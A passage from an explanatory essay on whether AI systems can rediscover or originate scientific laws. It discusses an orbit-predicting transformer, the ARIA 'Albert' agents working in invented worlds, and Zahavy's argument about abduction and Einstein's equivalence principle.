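The combined difference in feasibility could easily be chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. Even so, they don't show that AI beats published research.

 The published methods had to work in practice, whereas a plan on paper can promise more than anyone could deliver.

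The models did well when a solution used familiar methods and failed when it needed an analogy from a different field. These failures matter more for rediscovery than the low match rate, because a research problem can have several good solutions and a model shouldn't lose credit for finding a different one.

### A different law of gravity for each planetary system

A model can also make excellent predictions without discovering the law behind them. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The same law explains falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

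In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed from one solar system to the next.

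A model can predict a planet's path without any notion of force, because the planet's past positions lie on a smooth curve that the model can continue. The team also found that the model's predictions on new tasks had only a weak tendency to depend on the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that Newton added "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

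*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and examines which built-in assumptions would guide a transformer towards Newton's laws. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a program with a very different design that rediscovered Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and several conservation laws from a collection of experiments. The program started without any knowledge of physics, but its designers gave it a formal language for building physical concepts and a procedure for turning them into general laws.

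The orbital study is good evidence that accurate prediction isn't enough to show understanding. It is weaker evidence about a language model that can propose a law in words, test it and revise it, because the study's transformer was trained only on coordinates and nobody asked it to explain them.

### Invented universes

*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes tests that use made-up laws of nature, which no model can have read about. The agency's researchers built Albert, a system in which several AI agents share the work of a scientist. One makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses, and a third runs the experiments. Two more manage the project and keep a condensed record of it.

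Albert worked in five simulated worlds, covering physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology, and cause and effect. Each had hidden laws unlike those on Earth, which Albert had to find by experiment. In an invented physics, for example, objects might attract each other more strongly the farther apart they are. The researchers compared different language models by running Albert with each one.

ARIA saw a sharp improvement in models from the previous six months, though the improvement varied a lot between models and worlds. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how good the best models are.

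In a sixth world, Albert had to make the best possible material from a choice of 40 base compounds. There are 780 ways to choose two compounds and 9,880 ways to choose three, before deciding how much of each to use. Every experiment had a cost, so Albert also had to decide when to stop. The researchers tried four set-ups, from simple tool use to one in which the model could write its own optimisation programs and remember past strategies. Added complexity alone brought almost no benefit.

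Invented worlds avoid the problems of old text, and researchers can make as many as they like. They are still easier than real science in one respect, because Albert's designers had put a law there to find and experiments would eventually contradict a wrong guess. Einstein had neither advantage when he began work on gravity.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his argument on that difference. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's version of the distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, in which abduction can explain a surprising result by proposing a new rule. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't make the abductive "jump" to new premises.

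He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's mass makes no difference to how fast it falls. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because deduction needs premises, and the equivalence principle was a new premise.

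Zahavy says Einstein imagined a physicist in a lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. The acceleration would feel just like gravity, and Einstein concluded that the two were equivalent. Zahavy thinks this required a physical sense of falling that a language model doesn't have. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

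According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He also thinks a model that had Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak.

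Zahavy's own account of the history weakens the argument about errors. It bothered Einstein that Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electricity and magnetism worked through fields. So he had a problem to fix, even though it didn't show up in the measurements. Zahavy accepts that a model could find this kind of contradiction between theories by reading the literature. That leaves open whether a model could think of the right new premise.

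Several replies dispute that this takes a body, including Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026). According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Farmer accepts that most scientific abduction may depend on the senses and movement, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed structures are equivalent. For example, coordinates show that a curve the ancient Greeks got by slicing a cone is also the graph of y = x². Noticing that doesn't seem to require a sense of falling. The equivalence principle may even be a similar case, because physicists already had separate descriptions of gravity and acceleration.

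*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* makes a different objection, that a good hypothesis doesn't prove abduction produced it, because the model's training data is full of theories and explanations people have already worked out. This worry is reasonable when a modern model reproduces a known discovery, but weaker when the training data reliably excludes the discovery or the result is new. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbital study, called the AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture a real conceptual advance, according to 张, but said it still combined existing ideas.

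Zahavy says his proposal is meant for the physical sciences, and that a jump in mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends his question to mathematics. It describes four routes to new ideas and leaves open whether they all count as abduction. If there are several routes, a model could be good at one and bad at another, and a single test of "the jump" would not show the difference.

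The experiments so far don't settle whether Zahavy is right. Hla gave his model the lift thought experiment and it still failed, at work that Zahavy thinks better models can do. The orbital study supports Zahavy's point about induction, but its model never tried to explain anything. AInstein's failures with analogies from other fields come closest to what he would predict. However, those models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, and doing a task badly doesn't show that they are "structurally incapable" of it, as Zahavy puts it.

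*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to measure the jump more directly, using problems whose obvious answer is provably wrong. A familiar example from mathematics is to put points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line and count the largest possible number of regions. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so the obvious next number is 32, but the right answer is 31. A model that keeps giving the obvious answer to such problems is following the pattern instead of looking for another explanation.

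Vulcan was an obvious answer of this sort. Astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, so it made sense to try the same explanation for Mercury's orbit. But in 1907 nobody could prove that Vulcan didn't exist. Einstein had to look for a new theory while the old one still seemed respectable, which is harder than giving up an answer already shown to be wrong.
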